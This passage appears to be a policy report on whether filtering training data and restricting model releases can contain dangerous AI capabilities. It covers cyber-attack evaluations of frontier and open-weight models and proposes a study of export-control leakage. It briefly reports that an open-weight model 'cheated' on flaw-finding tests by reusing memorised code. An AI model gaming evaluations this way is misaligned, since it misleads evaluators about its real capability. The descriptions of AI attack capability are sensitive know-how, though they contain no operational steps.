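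The games that this model read still included the replies, so Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games in which no check occurs. Those models chose among legal replies nearly as well as fully trained ones, and they had also learned some of the rule. Marosi and Antal tested them on pairs of positions with the same two moves, where the move that was legal in one position was illegal in the other. The largest model preferred the legal move in both positions in 78 per cent of pairs, compared with 93 to 97 per cent for fully trained models. The models may have learned this from the way players avoid moving their king onto an attacked square even when they are not in check.

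So far this supports the distinction. But Marosi and Antal also found that a skill and a set of facts responded to missing data in the same way. They measured both in odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If a model trains on only a fraction f of the examples, then

odds = f × (odds with all the examples) + (1 − f) × (odds with none)

Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time with all the examples (odds of 9) and 50 per cent of the time with none (odds of 1). With a tenth of the examples, the odds are 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, and the model is right about 64 per cent of the time. A tenth of the examples thus produces more than a third of the gain in accuracy, which is one reason why filters that miss some of the data are less effective than expected.

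The formula closely predicted how chess models responded to check. It also predicted how well a 7-billion-parameter model could name the capitals of countries, which is factual knowledge. For most other skills, Marosi and Antal had to adjust the formula to fit their results.

Facts are not always easy to remove either. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers gave a model further training on Persian text with certain facts removed. When they removed only sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a person and a birthplace, the model still got many of the facts right. The researchers think it connected information from different sentences in the same document. It could also carry over facts it had already learned in English. The model got fewer facts right after a broader removal, while removing a similar amount of other text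 made almost no difference.

Some skills, however, disappear almost entirely. Marosi and Antal tested models on a notation for molecules in which a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. A model that had never trained on this convention gave the correct digit a probability of 0.04 per cent. Chess skills could also be narrow. When Marosi and Antal taught a model to answer a knight's check, which a player can't block with another piece, it got no better at positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

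The result therefore depends mostly on how much of the removed knowledge a model can still learn from the remaining data. Facts are often easier to remove than reasoning skills, because other facts don't imply them, while much of the remaining data exercises reasoning. But a widely repeated fact can survive a careless filter, and an arbitrary rule that appears nowhere else is easy to remove even if using it takes skill. This is the same idea as the elasticity of substitution between research inputs, applied to training data.

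Marosi and Antal's results also help to explain why filtering can look both strong and weak. As their chess models improved, leaving checks out of training had a larger effect, and the filtered model's odds of a legal reply fell from about 13 per cent of a fully trained model's odds to little more than 1 per cent. But a filtered model that later received the missing examples needed less than 1 per cent of the data that a new model would need, or up to 7.5 per cent including a warm-up, and better models needed less. An invented rule of equal difficulty took between 2.4 and 16 times as much data to learn as the real one, so the model must already have learned something relevant to the real rule. Marosi and Antal found the same pattern when they withheld the programming language Rust from a model with 7 billion parameters.

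Filtering therefore looks useful for delaying weapons capabilities that depend on specialised facts, or making them harder to acquire, as long as those facts are also hard to find elsewhere. It looks less promising for cyber skills, but the evidence there is thinner. None of these experiments removed computer security knowledge from a strong coding model and then tested whether it could find software flaws. The main evidence that such a filter would fail is Anthropic's account of how one model acquired its cyber skills.

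## How long limits on releasing AI models have held

A developer that cannot remove a dangerous skill from a model can still limit who uses the model. How much this achieves depends on the catch-up time, the time between when a capability first appears in a restricted model and when it appears in one that the excluded party can use. Most recent estimates range from three to eight months, and they differ partly because evaluators measure different things.

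### What catch-up time measures

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple formula. If an open-weight model released on date D gets a certain score, and T is the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as well, the gap is D − T. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, scored 51 on a general index of AI ability. A closed model had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the gap was 3.4 months. But the best closed model already scored 60, and the formula can't show when an open-weight model will get there.

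A gap in months also doesn't show how much worse the trailing model is, because that depends on how fast the leaders improve. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every eight months, open-weight models that trail by eight months can handle tasks half as long. If the doubling time and the gap both fall to four months, open-weight models will seem to be catching up but will still handle tasks only half as long.

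Lyptus Research estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about 5.7 months, so by its figures they can complete tasks about half as long.

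Estimates of how far one AI model trails another can differ severalfold depending on the tests used. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it found the model about as capable as one from eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, it matched American models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and some were unpublished, so DeepSeek could not have prepared for those. *How far behind are open models* found more widely that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

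How long a limit holds also depends on who is excluded. A Chinese software company, an American bug hunter and a criminal gang may all lack access to a restricted model, but they have different alternatives. The American may be able to buy access to a rival company's closed model, although the rival may also block some cyber requests. Most evaluators measure the time until an open-weight model catches up, because anyone can run such a model and its developer can't withdraw it.

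Rivals can catch up quickly by training on the restricted model's answers or through their own research. Tighter access might have slowed rivals who used the model's answers, but not those who would have caught up through their own research anyway.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a paper and a much smaller version, then released larger versions in May and August.

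On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released their own model of the same size. They had adapted the public code for Grover, the fake-news generator, and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. Catching up therefore took just over six months. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a replication in June, but his model was weaker and he decided not to release it then.

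OpenAI released the full model in November, less than nine months after announcing it. It reported that people found the model's text convincing, and that its own detector caught about 95 per cent of that text but was not good enough to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and hoped the staged release would be a useful example for developers of more powerful models.

The lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay prevented any. Few people may have wanted machine-written propaganda in 2019, or the model may not have been good enough to be worth using. OpenAI had also publicly described its method, and the model was cheap enough for two graduates to rebuild. Leading models now cost far more and their developers reveal much less about them, yet recent estimates put open-weight models behind them by close to the same six months.

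### Who can use Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. That day, Willison (2026) reported the company's view that the software industry needed time to prepare for a model with such hacking skills.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes the terms of access to the model under Project Glasswing. The programme began with twelve partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to defend their own software and open-source software. Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models. Independent researchers, who find flaws in other companies' software and sell their reports through "bug bounty" programmes, did not get access either.

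Anthropic loosened the limit in stages. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access if they met Anthropic's security requirements. Many were in industries such as power, water and healthcare. The same month, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of this class that was open to the public but blocked cyber work that could be used for attack as well as defence. The American government's order then suspended foreign access for several weeks.

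In August, business customers could start scanning their own code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't give the model their own instructions, so they can't ask it to write an attack.

OpenAI made a similar split within one model. According to its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while selected testers can use more of its cyber abilities. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

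Ordinary customers lose almost nothing by this. But the public model still has the skill, so the limit is only as strong as the safeguards that stop people from using that skill.

### How far open-weight models trail

The most detailed estimate for cyber skills comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in July 2026.

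AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. It also used simulated company networks. The main one requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model that did about equally well and compared the release dates.

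CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a statistical method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, so that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI's scale allows models to be compared even if they took different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April 2026, scored 1,260. This means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times as high as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

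Epoch AI has estimated how far open-weight models lag in general ability and, more recently, in cyber skills. The cyber estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Tested on | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
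| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects | About 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All subjects | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best available, early 2026 | General index | 4 on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 |

AISI summarises its results as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But the gap was more than seven months in the main simulated attack, where DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that was itself not among the best at the time. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall in them because it loses track of a long plan, rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

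AISI warns against applying its cyber figure to other capabilities. The table supports this warning, since GLM-5.2 was closer to the leaders in cyber than in general ability. The two gaps have also moved in opposite directions, with Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap growing from three months to four while AISI's estimate of the cyber gap was shrinking. None of these figures measures the gap in biology, which a developer could widen by filtering the training data.

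The estimates also mostly compare open-weight models with closed models that anyone could buy. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi points out that a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 makes sense only if one ignores models like Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 and Mythos Preview at 57. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only ten weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. AISI cautioned that its July result could not predict whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

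### When open-weight models reached Mythos Preview's level

One possible measure of catching up is whether a model can complete AISI's 32-step attack. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by the end of the month. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. By this measure, it caught up in under four months. But it completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April. On ExploitBench, it never built an attack that gave full control of the target, while the leading American models did so for about half of the 41 flaws.

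GLM-5.3 came closer to matching Mythos Preview a month later. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic ran ExploitBench on both models. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. This would mean that GLM-5.3 took between four and five months to catch up.

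Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning governments about open-weight competitors, so independent results deserve more weight, but they are less clear. If Barry's figure counts from GLM-5.3's release, it puts the model at the level closed models had reached in January or February, before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular also found a longer gap. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, which Irregular compares with a progression it first saw in a closed model from December 2025.

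Irregular's work also gives a reason to doubt the near tie on ExploitBench. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs, the model used code memorised from training in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. ExploitBench also uses an open-source program. But closed models memorise code too, so it isn't obvious whether this favours open or closed models.

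Whether Chinese developers learned from American models is disputed. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on answers from Fable 5, a practice called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at cyber attacks, because Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from answering advanced hacking questions. If so, the block kept Kimi K3 from learning Fable 5's advanced hacking skills, even though it learned other abilities from the model.

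The timing makes this less convincing. Fable 5 came out in June, foreigners could not use it for several weeks, and Kimi K3 appeared in mid-July. A model that was worse at long, difficult tasks would show much the same pattern. GLM-5.3's results in August also suggest that a developer can give a model strong cyber skills without being able to buy answers on the subject from Anthropic.

At least one of Anthropic's rivals would have developed a similar cyberattack capability anyway. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's full simulated attacks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, too soon to have copied it. OpenAI's safeguards on the public version kept attackers from using the capability freely, but Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview could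 not have kept it scarce for long on their own.

Restricted models have meanwhile improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had no human defenders and lacked some common protections. AISI has not yet published results for open-weight models on this network, so it is unclear how far they are behind the Astra models.

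A different test suggests that open-weight models are fairly close on easier targets. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, the evaluation company Vals found that a restricted OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. In the harder break-in, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. An attempt cost two or three dollars with DeepSeek and between 17 and 46 dollars with OpenAI's model, so an attacker who can afford many attempts may not need the best model.

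### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reports that about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model in an earlier version.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, where volunteers often do the repairs. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, which Mythos Preview estimated contained 6,202 serious flaws. Security experts had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

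The count was taken early, since developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and it probably missed some repairs that developers hadn't announced. But Anthropic concluded that checking and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, rather than finding them. Companies also fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks without the restricted model, using one that Anthropic sold to the public.

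Mosk's study is more independent. He compared 13 large American firms that had access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that did not. The number of flaws the two groups disclosed had been fairly stable until early 2026. The American firms then more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. They took no longer than before to fix the flaws.

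The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, and Anthropic chose partners with a lot of widely used software. Against 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40 per cent, according to a summary that Mediafax reproduces. That figure may be too low, because Anthropic left many of its partners unnamed and some of them could be among the 26.

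Firms without access may have benefited indirectly. Independent researchers who had worked only on the American firms' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They had apparently moved to avoid competing with Mythos Preview.

The evidence on attacks is less encouraging than it first looks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the American firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change, so much of the fall reflects the larger number of disclosures. Mosk takes the pattern as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. It shows that publishing many more flaws didn't bring more attacks on them, which was a real risk, but not that attacks became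 less common. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the repairs, which protect only those who install them.

### Did the limits fail or do their job?

The argument that the restriction failed is that the capability spread within months. OpenAI had a similar capability almost immediately, and according to Anthropic's own test, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had caught up by August. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to reach this level within 6 to 12 months. If its test is right, the first open-weight rival took about two months. Chinese and Russian companies never got Mythos Preview to protect their own software, which people in other countries also use. Attackers could soon download a model that helps them find flaws in that software.

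The case for success is that Anthropic was only trying to gain time. It had already said in its launch statement that such capabilities would spread before long, and that partners should find and fix flaws first. On this view, the four or five months it took others to catch up were a head start, and their value depends on how much defenders did with them. In theory, a delay is valuable only if somebody builds defences in the meantime, and some defenders plainly did.

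Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, offers a third possibility, that the delay hardly mattered. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of harm. He became less sure after a wave of critical flaws in October, but still mostly stood by the argument.

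The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence of what would have happened if the model had been released in April. By August, defenders had been repairing software for months, and an attacker with the same model in April would have found many more unrepaired flaws. The wave of disclosures in October doesn't settle the matter either, because it can mean that defenders are finding flaws, and Lambert notes that a flaw is only one step towards a successful attack. But he also describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, even after Mozilla had made hundreds of repairs to the browser in the spring.

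The second reading best fits the evidence on Mythos Preview. The limit gave large software companies a head start, and they used it. It did much less for open-source projects, whose maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. A longer delay would have helped them only if they also had more people to write fixes.

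## What data would show whether a restriction leaks

In Anthropic's own test, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building attacks after four or five months. We can't tell from that catch-up time how much the limit on Mythos Preview leaked, because nobody knows how long Z.ai would have taken without open research and other companies' models to draw on. The leak could be anywhere from almost nothing, if Z.ai would have taken five months anyway, to almost everything, if it would have taken five years.

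### The leakage rate

A leakage rate makes this comparison explicit:

leakage rate = 1 − (observed loss of capability ÷ loss expected if no substitute existed)

Suppose a foreign mapping company wanted to buy the restricted American satellite-image software in January 2021. The control was due to lapse in January 2023, so a company with no licence and no substitute would have waited 24 months. If the company had an equally good program of its own after 6 months, it avoided 18 of those 24 months, and the leakage rate is 75 per cent.

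Dividing by the delay that officials were aiming for would make the rate depend on their ambitions, although it would be simpler. An official who promised a ten-year delay would seem to have a leakier rule than one who promised two years, even if the rules were identical.

The formula also works for quality. Suppose the American software finds 80 per cent of the vehicles in a set of photographs, the company's old methods find 40 per cent, and its substitute finds 70 per cent. The company has lost 10 points out of a possible 40, so the rate is again 75 per cent. The two rates will often differ, because a company may get a poor substitute early or a good one late, and a study should report both.

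If the rule leads the company to build something better than it would have bought, the observed loss is negative and the rate exceeds 100 per cent. If the company never wanted the software, both losses are zero and the rate is undefined.

The expected loss is harder to estimate than the observed loss. Both are estimates, since the observed loss depends on when the company would have had the capability without the rule, but similar unrestricted work gives some guide to that. We have no such guide to what would have happened with the rule and no substitutes, because the open literature was always available.

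Researchers can still put upper and lower limits on the expected loss. If the excluded party can buy the product once the control ends, it can't lose more time than the control lasted, which was 36 months for the satellite software. For a restriction with no end date, the time the original developers took is a rough upper limit, since a later team at least knows that the goal is possible. Losses at companies with few substitutes, such as small ones that employ no programmers, could provide a lower limit, since a company with no substitutes should lose at least as much.

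If these limits are 12 and 36 months, an observed delay of 6 months means a leakage rate between 50 and 83 per cent. If the observed delay could be anything from 3 to 9 months, the range widens to between 25 and 92 per cent. That range is too wide for comparing two rules, but it would still justify rejecting a claim that nothing leaked.

### A study of the satellite-image rule

The American control on satellite-image software, which nobody seems to have evaluated, would suit a difference-in-differences study that uses mostly public data.

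The treated group would be foreign work on detecting objects in satellite images. "Foreign" should mean teams with no member in the United States or Canada, because exports to Canada needed no licence. The comparison group would be foreign work on detection in medical images, such as finding tumours in scans. Both fields take their methods from general computer vision and need images labelled by experts, but the rule covered only the satellite work.

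Researchers would have to sort papers, patents and code by content. Sorting by conference, as Li and colleagues did for AI as a whole, would put many satellite papers under general vision. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues studied the 2007 rule on exports to China, they had to convert control codes into customs codes, which counted some unrestricted products as restricted. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller. Researchers should label several hundred documents by hand and check their sorting software against them. The datasets a paper uses are a good clue, since anyone who tests a method on xView or DOTA is working on overhead images.

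For each outcome, they would then estimate an equation for every topic and half-year:

outcome = the topic's usual level + changes common to all topics + the effect in that half-year (satellite topics only) + chance variation

Liu and colleagues estimated effects on Chinese firms year by year, measuring each against 2006. In a study of a restriction, the estimates from before the rule would show whether the two groups were following similar trends, and the later estimates would show whether a loss appeared at once, grew or faded. A single average for all three years could hide a loss that lasted only six months, which a leaky rule might produce.

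Comparing satellite papers with medical imaging papers alone could hide a loss caused by the rule, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 increased interest in satellite images everywhere. American researchers provide a second comparison, since they lived through the same events but could use American software without an export licence. If satellite papers grew 20 percentage points less than medical papers abroad and 15 points less in the United States, only the remaining 5 points would count as a possible effect of the rule. This comparison is also imperfect, because the rule restricted what American companies could show their foreign employees.

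Counts of papers and patents would show how much work foreign teams did, and public code would show what they built. Benchmark scores come closer to measuring capability. A point on a satellite benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on a medical one, so the study should measure how many months foreign teams took to match each score after an American team first reached it. Foreign teams may already have been ahead on some satellite benchmarks in 2019. If so, the rule could have kept little from them, at least in published methods.

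The study would also track where foreign satellite researchers get their ideas by calculating what share of their references are to American satellite work and what share are to general vision research from any country.

### What each result would mean

| Conclusion | Foreign satellite work, relative to the comparison | References in foreign satellite papers | Licences and sales |
|---|---|---|---|
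| Containment | Output and scores fall and stay down | Fewer to American satellite work, no more to general vision | Refusals or lost sales |
| Substitution | Output and scores recover, or never fall | Fewer to American satellite work, more to general vision | Refusals or lost sales |
| The rule bound almost nobody | No change | No change | Few applications and few lost sales |

The references are a weaker test than they look, because foreign engineers could still read and cite American papers about the restricted software. Unchanged output and references could therefore mean either that engineers quickly found substitutes or that the rule affected almost nobody. Licence and sales records are needed to tell which happened. Searching papers and code for the names of American commercial products would also help, since the rule restricted those products.

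The study would most likely find that the rule restricted almost nobody. When it took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that it did not expect a material increase in paperwork from exporters. That is fairly weak evidence, because the statement was routine and BIS handles so many applications. It processed nearly 38,000 licence applications in the 2023 fiscal year, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, so even 380 for satellite software would have added only 1 per cent. There are better reasons to expect that the rule had little effect: the definition was narrow, a programmer could easily avoid it, and much of the relevant research was already public. If hardly anyone lost access, the study can't estimate leakage, and the rule would not prove that restrictions leak.

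### Who holds the data

Most of what the study needs is free. The records that would show whether the rule bound anyone are the hardest to get.

| Data | Holder | What is public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and references | OpenAlex, a database run by a non-profit organisation | All of it | Missing affiliations and duplicate versions |
| Patents | National patent offices | Most applications, about 18 months after filing | No trade secrets or classified inventions |
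| Code | GitHub and similar sites | Public projects, with their dates and copies | No private code, and users choose what location to give |
| Ancestry of open-weight models | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | The model a developer started from, if the developer names it | Voluntary, with little from 2020 |
| Researchers' moves | OpenAlex, the researcher registry ORCID, employers and LinkedIn | Affiliations on papers and public profiles | People who stop publishing drop out of view |
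| American licence applications and refusals | BIS | Some totals | Individual applications are confidential |
| Chinese export registrations | China's commerce ministry | The rules and the blank form | No public entries to study |

No single database of papers is complete. Li and colleagues combined OpenAlex's citation records with DBLP, a catalogue of computer-science publications, and CSRankings, which groups conferences by field. A study of satellite imaging would also need engineering and remote-sensing journals, which a list of leading AI conferences leaves out.

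Model ancestry will matter more for later restrictions than for this one. If a developer adapts an open-weight model without saying so, comparing the two models' parameters can sometimes reveal the link. Training a new model on another model's answers leaves no such trace, which is one reason the dispute over whether Moonshot AI copied Fable 5 is hard to settle.

BIS could quickly count the applications to export the satellite software and sort them by date, country and decision. This is possible because exporters apply through its online system, and for this software BIS told them to give the control number and a detailed technical description.

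The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, to report some of this information to two congressional committees every year. For each application, the report must give the exporter, the item and its control number, the end user, the estimated value and the decision. But the law covers only recipients that are on certain US lists of restricted parties and are in countries under a US arms embargo. Each report covers the previous year, so none will go back as far as the satellite rule. The law exempts everything except the aggregate statistics from public disclosure.

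Licensing totals are useful only if they are detailed enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* states that BIS granted 16 new licences to companies on its main restricted list in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under President Biden. These figures suggest a much stricter policy, but they cover periods of very different lengths and come from an agency praising its new leadership. They also don't show what happened to any one kind of software. Britain's Department for Business and Trade publishes more detail. Its *Strategic export controls* (2026) gives licensing decisions for each destination country, including the outcome and the type of goods. BIS could publish similar tables by control number and round small figures that might identify a company.

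BIS also inspects foreign buyers. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports 1,840 checks in 73 countries during the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment. An inspector can confirm that a machine is where the buyer said it would be, but is much less likely to find out whether somebody copied a program.

Even complete licence records would miss sales that companies gave up without applying for a licence, as many American exporters did after the 2007 rule. Researchers could ask satellite-software companies about such sales in a confidential survey. They could also check the public comments that BIS invited until March 2020, because companies that expected the rule to hurt them had a reason to write.

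China's registration rule could provide a record of exports from before licensing begins, which the American rule lacked. Registrations must include the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, use and expected value, according to *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong financial news agency 經濟通. ChinaTalk adds that the form also includes a secrecy grade. If China later licenses some of the listed technologies and drops others from the final version, researchers could compare the two groups, much as Liu and colleagues did with the 2007 American rule.

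The register has serious gaps, though. The commerce ministry leaves exporters to judge whether their technology is on the list, and registration ends when the revised catalogue takes effect. On 20 November, Akin still considered it unclear which activities exporters had to register. Companies may also have hurried to complete deals before licensing began, so the register may not show a normal year. Outside researchers would need the ministry's permission to see it.

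### What could mislead the study

Companies may react before a rule takes effect. The satellite rule came into force on the day BIS published it, so few outsiders could have prepared for its exact terms. But BIS had named computer vision as a possible target in November 2018, and foreign buyers may have started looking for other suppliers then. The study should end its baseline in October 2018 and report the next 14 months separately. Liu and colleagues' baseline year, 2006, may include some early reactions because American officials published their draft that July.

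Unpublished research is a bigger problem, especially for a technology that armies want. If the rule pushed foreign teams to work in secret, their public output would fall, and the drop would look like containment in the study's data. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how inspectors could detect forbidden research under an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI. He cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster of that size.

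Some of Scher's remedies would also work here. He suggests systematically collecting AI literature, as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, does with scientific literature. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. The study could likewise look for foreign satellite researchers who stopped publishing after January 2020 but kept their jobs. Procurement notices and job advertisements might show where the work went. Without such checks, an estimate based on public work is best treated as a minimum for leakage.

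Satellite researchers who move into medical imaging would contaminate the comparison group and make the loss look larger than it is. The study could repeat its estimates without people whose publication records show work in both fields. It could also use more distant comparison groups, such as factory defect inspection or speech recognition. If the estimated loss shrinks as the comparison gets more distant, movement between the fields probably inflated the original estimate.

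Medical imaging research also surged in 2020, just as the rule began, because researchers rushed to detect Covid-19 in chest scans. This would make satellite research look as if it had fallen behind. Excluding chest scans and any paper that mentions the disease would remove most of the distortion, but not all, since some researchers dropped other medical projects to work on Covid-19.

The sample must also be large enough to detect the effect. Suppose foreign teams published 1,200 satellite papers and 3,600 medical papers in both the three years before the rule and the three years after. Chance alone would make the estimated effect uncertain by about 9 per cent either way. With 100 satellite patents and 300 medical patents in each period, the uncertainty would be about 30 per cent, and the study could easily miss a 25 per cent loss of satellite patents.

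Counting more papers doesn't help if a single event, such as the release of a large public dataset, affects all of satellite imaging at once. The researchers should therefore split both fields into narrower topics, such as detecting ships, aircraft, tumours or polyps, and give more weight to comparison topics that followed the satellite trend before the rule. They could then repeat the analysis as if the rule had applied to each comparison topic in turn. If there are 19 comparison topics and satellite imaging shows a larger fall than any of them, the chance of that happening by luck is about 1 in 20.

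The last threat is that the United States was restricting advanced chips over the same years. In October 2019 it had also put several Chinese computer-vision companies, including SenseTime and Megvii, on its list of restricted firms. Medical imaging needs processors too, so comparing it with satellite work within China would remove part of the effect. It would be better to exclude China from the main estimate and look at countries such as Germany, Japan and India, because the satellite rule applied to almost every country, while the chip controls mainly targeted China. If only Chinese satellite work slowed, the cause might be the chip controls, or it might be that BIS approved satellite licences for Germany and refused them for China. Only the licence records could show whether BIS had treated the two countries differently.

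All this leaves the researchers many choices, and they could unintentionally favour those that produce a striking result. They should publish their definitions, comparison topics and tests before they look at what happened after 2020.

### A test on models

An experiment on AI models can approximate what would have happened without substitutes, which a historical study can't observe. It would extend existing work on data filtering by removing a whole subfield's papers and code from a model's training data, then testing how much of the lost capability neighbouring subfields can restore.

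Researchers would train three versions of a language model from scratch, replacing any text they removed with other text so that each version was trained on the same amount. They would use the same definition of satellite imaging as the historical study. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Missing from its training data | Score on satellite tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | 70 |
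| Filtered | Satellite detection | 50 |
| Isolated | Satellite detection and neighbouring fields | 30 |

The estimated loss when no substitute exists is 40 points, based on the isolated version. The filtered version lost 20 points, so the leakage rate is 1 − 20/40, or 50 per cent.

The researchers would then train the filtered version further on new material about general vision and medical imaging. If its score rises to 60, it has recovered half of what it was missing and the leakage rate rises to 75 per cent. They should train another copy on the same amount of unrelated text, because part of the improvement may come from extra training of any kind. Training a third copy on the removed satellite material would show how much less text the model needs when it has direct access. If it needs a hundred times as much text from neighbouring fields to make the same gain, the restriction has made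 the capability considerably harder to regain, though still possible.

Researchers should have the model write a program that trains a detector for satellite photographs. They should then run the program with a fixed amount of computing power and score the detector on unpublished photographs. A multiple-choice exam would be a worse test because it would mainly measure whether the model remembers facts about satellite imaging. The researchers should test the model with and without access to a search engine, since a real engineer would have one.

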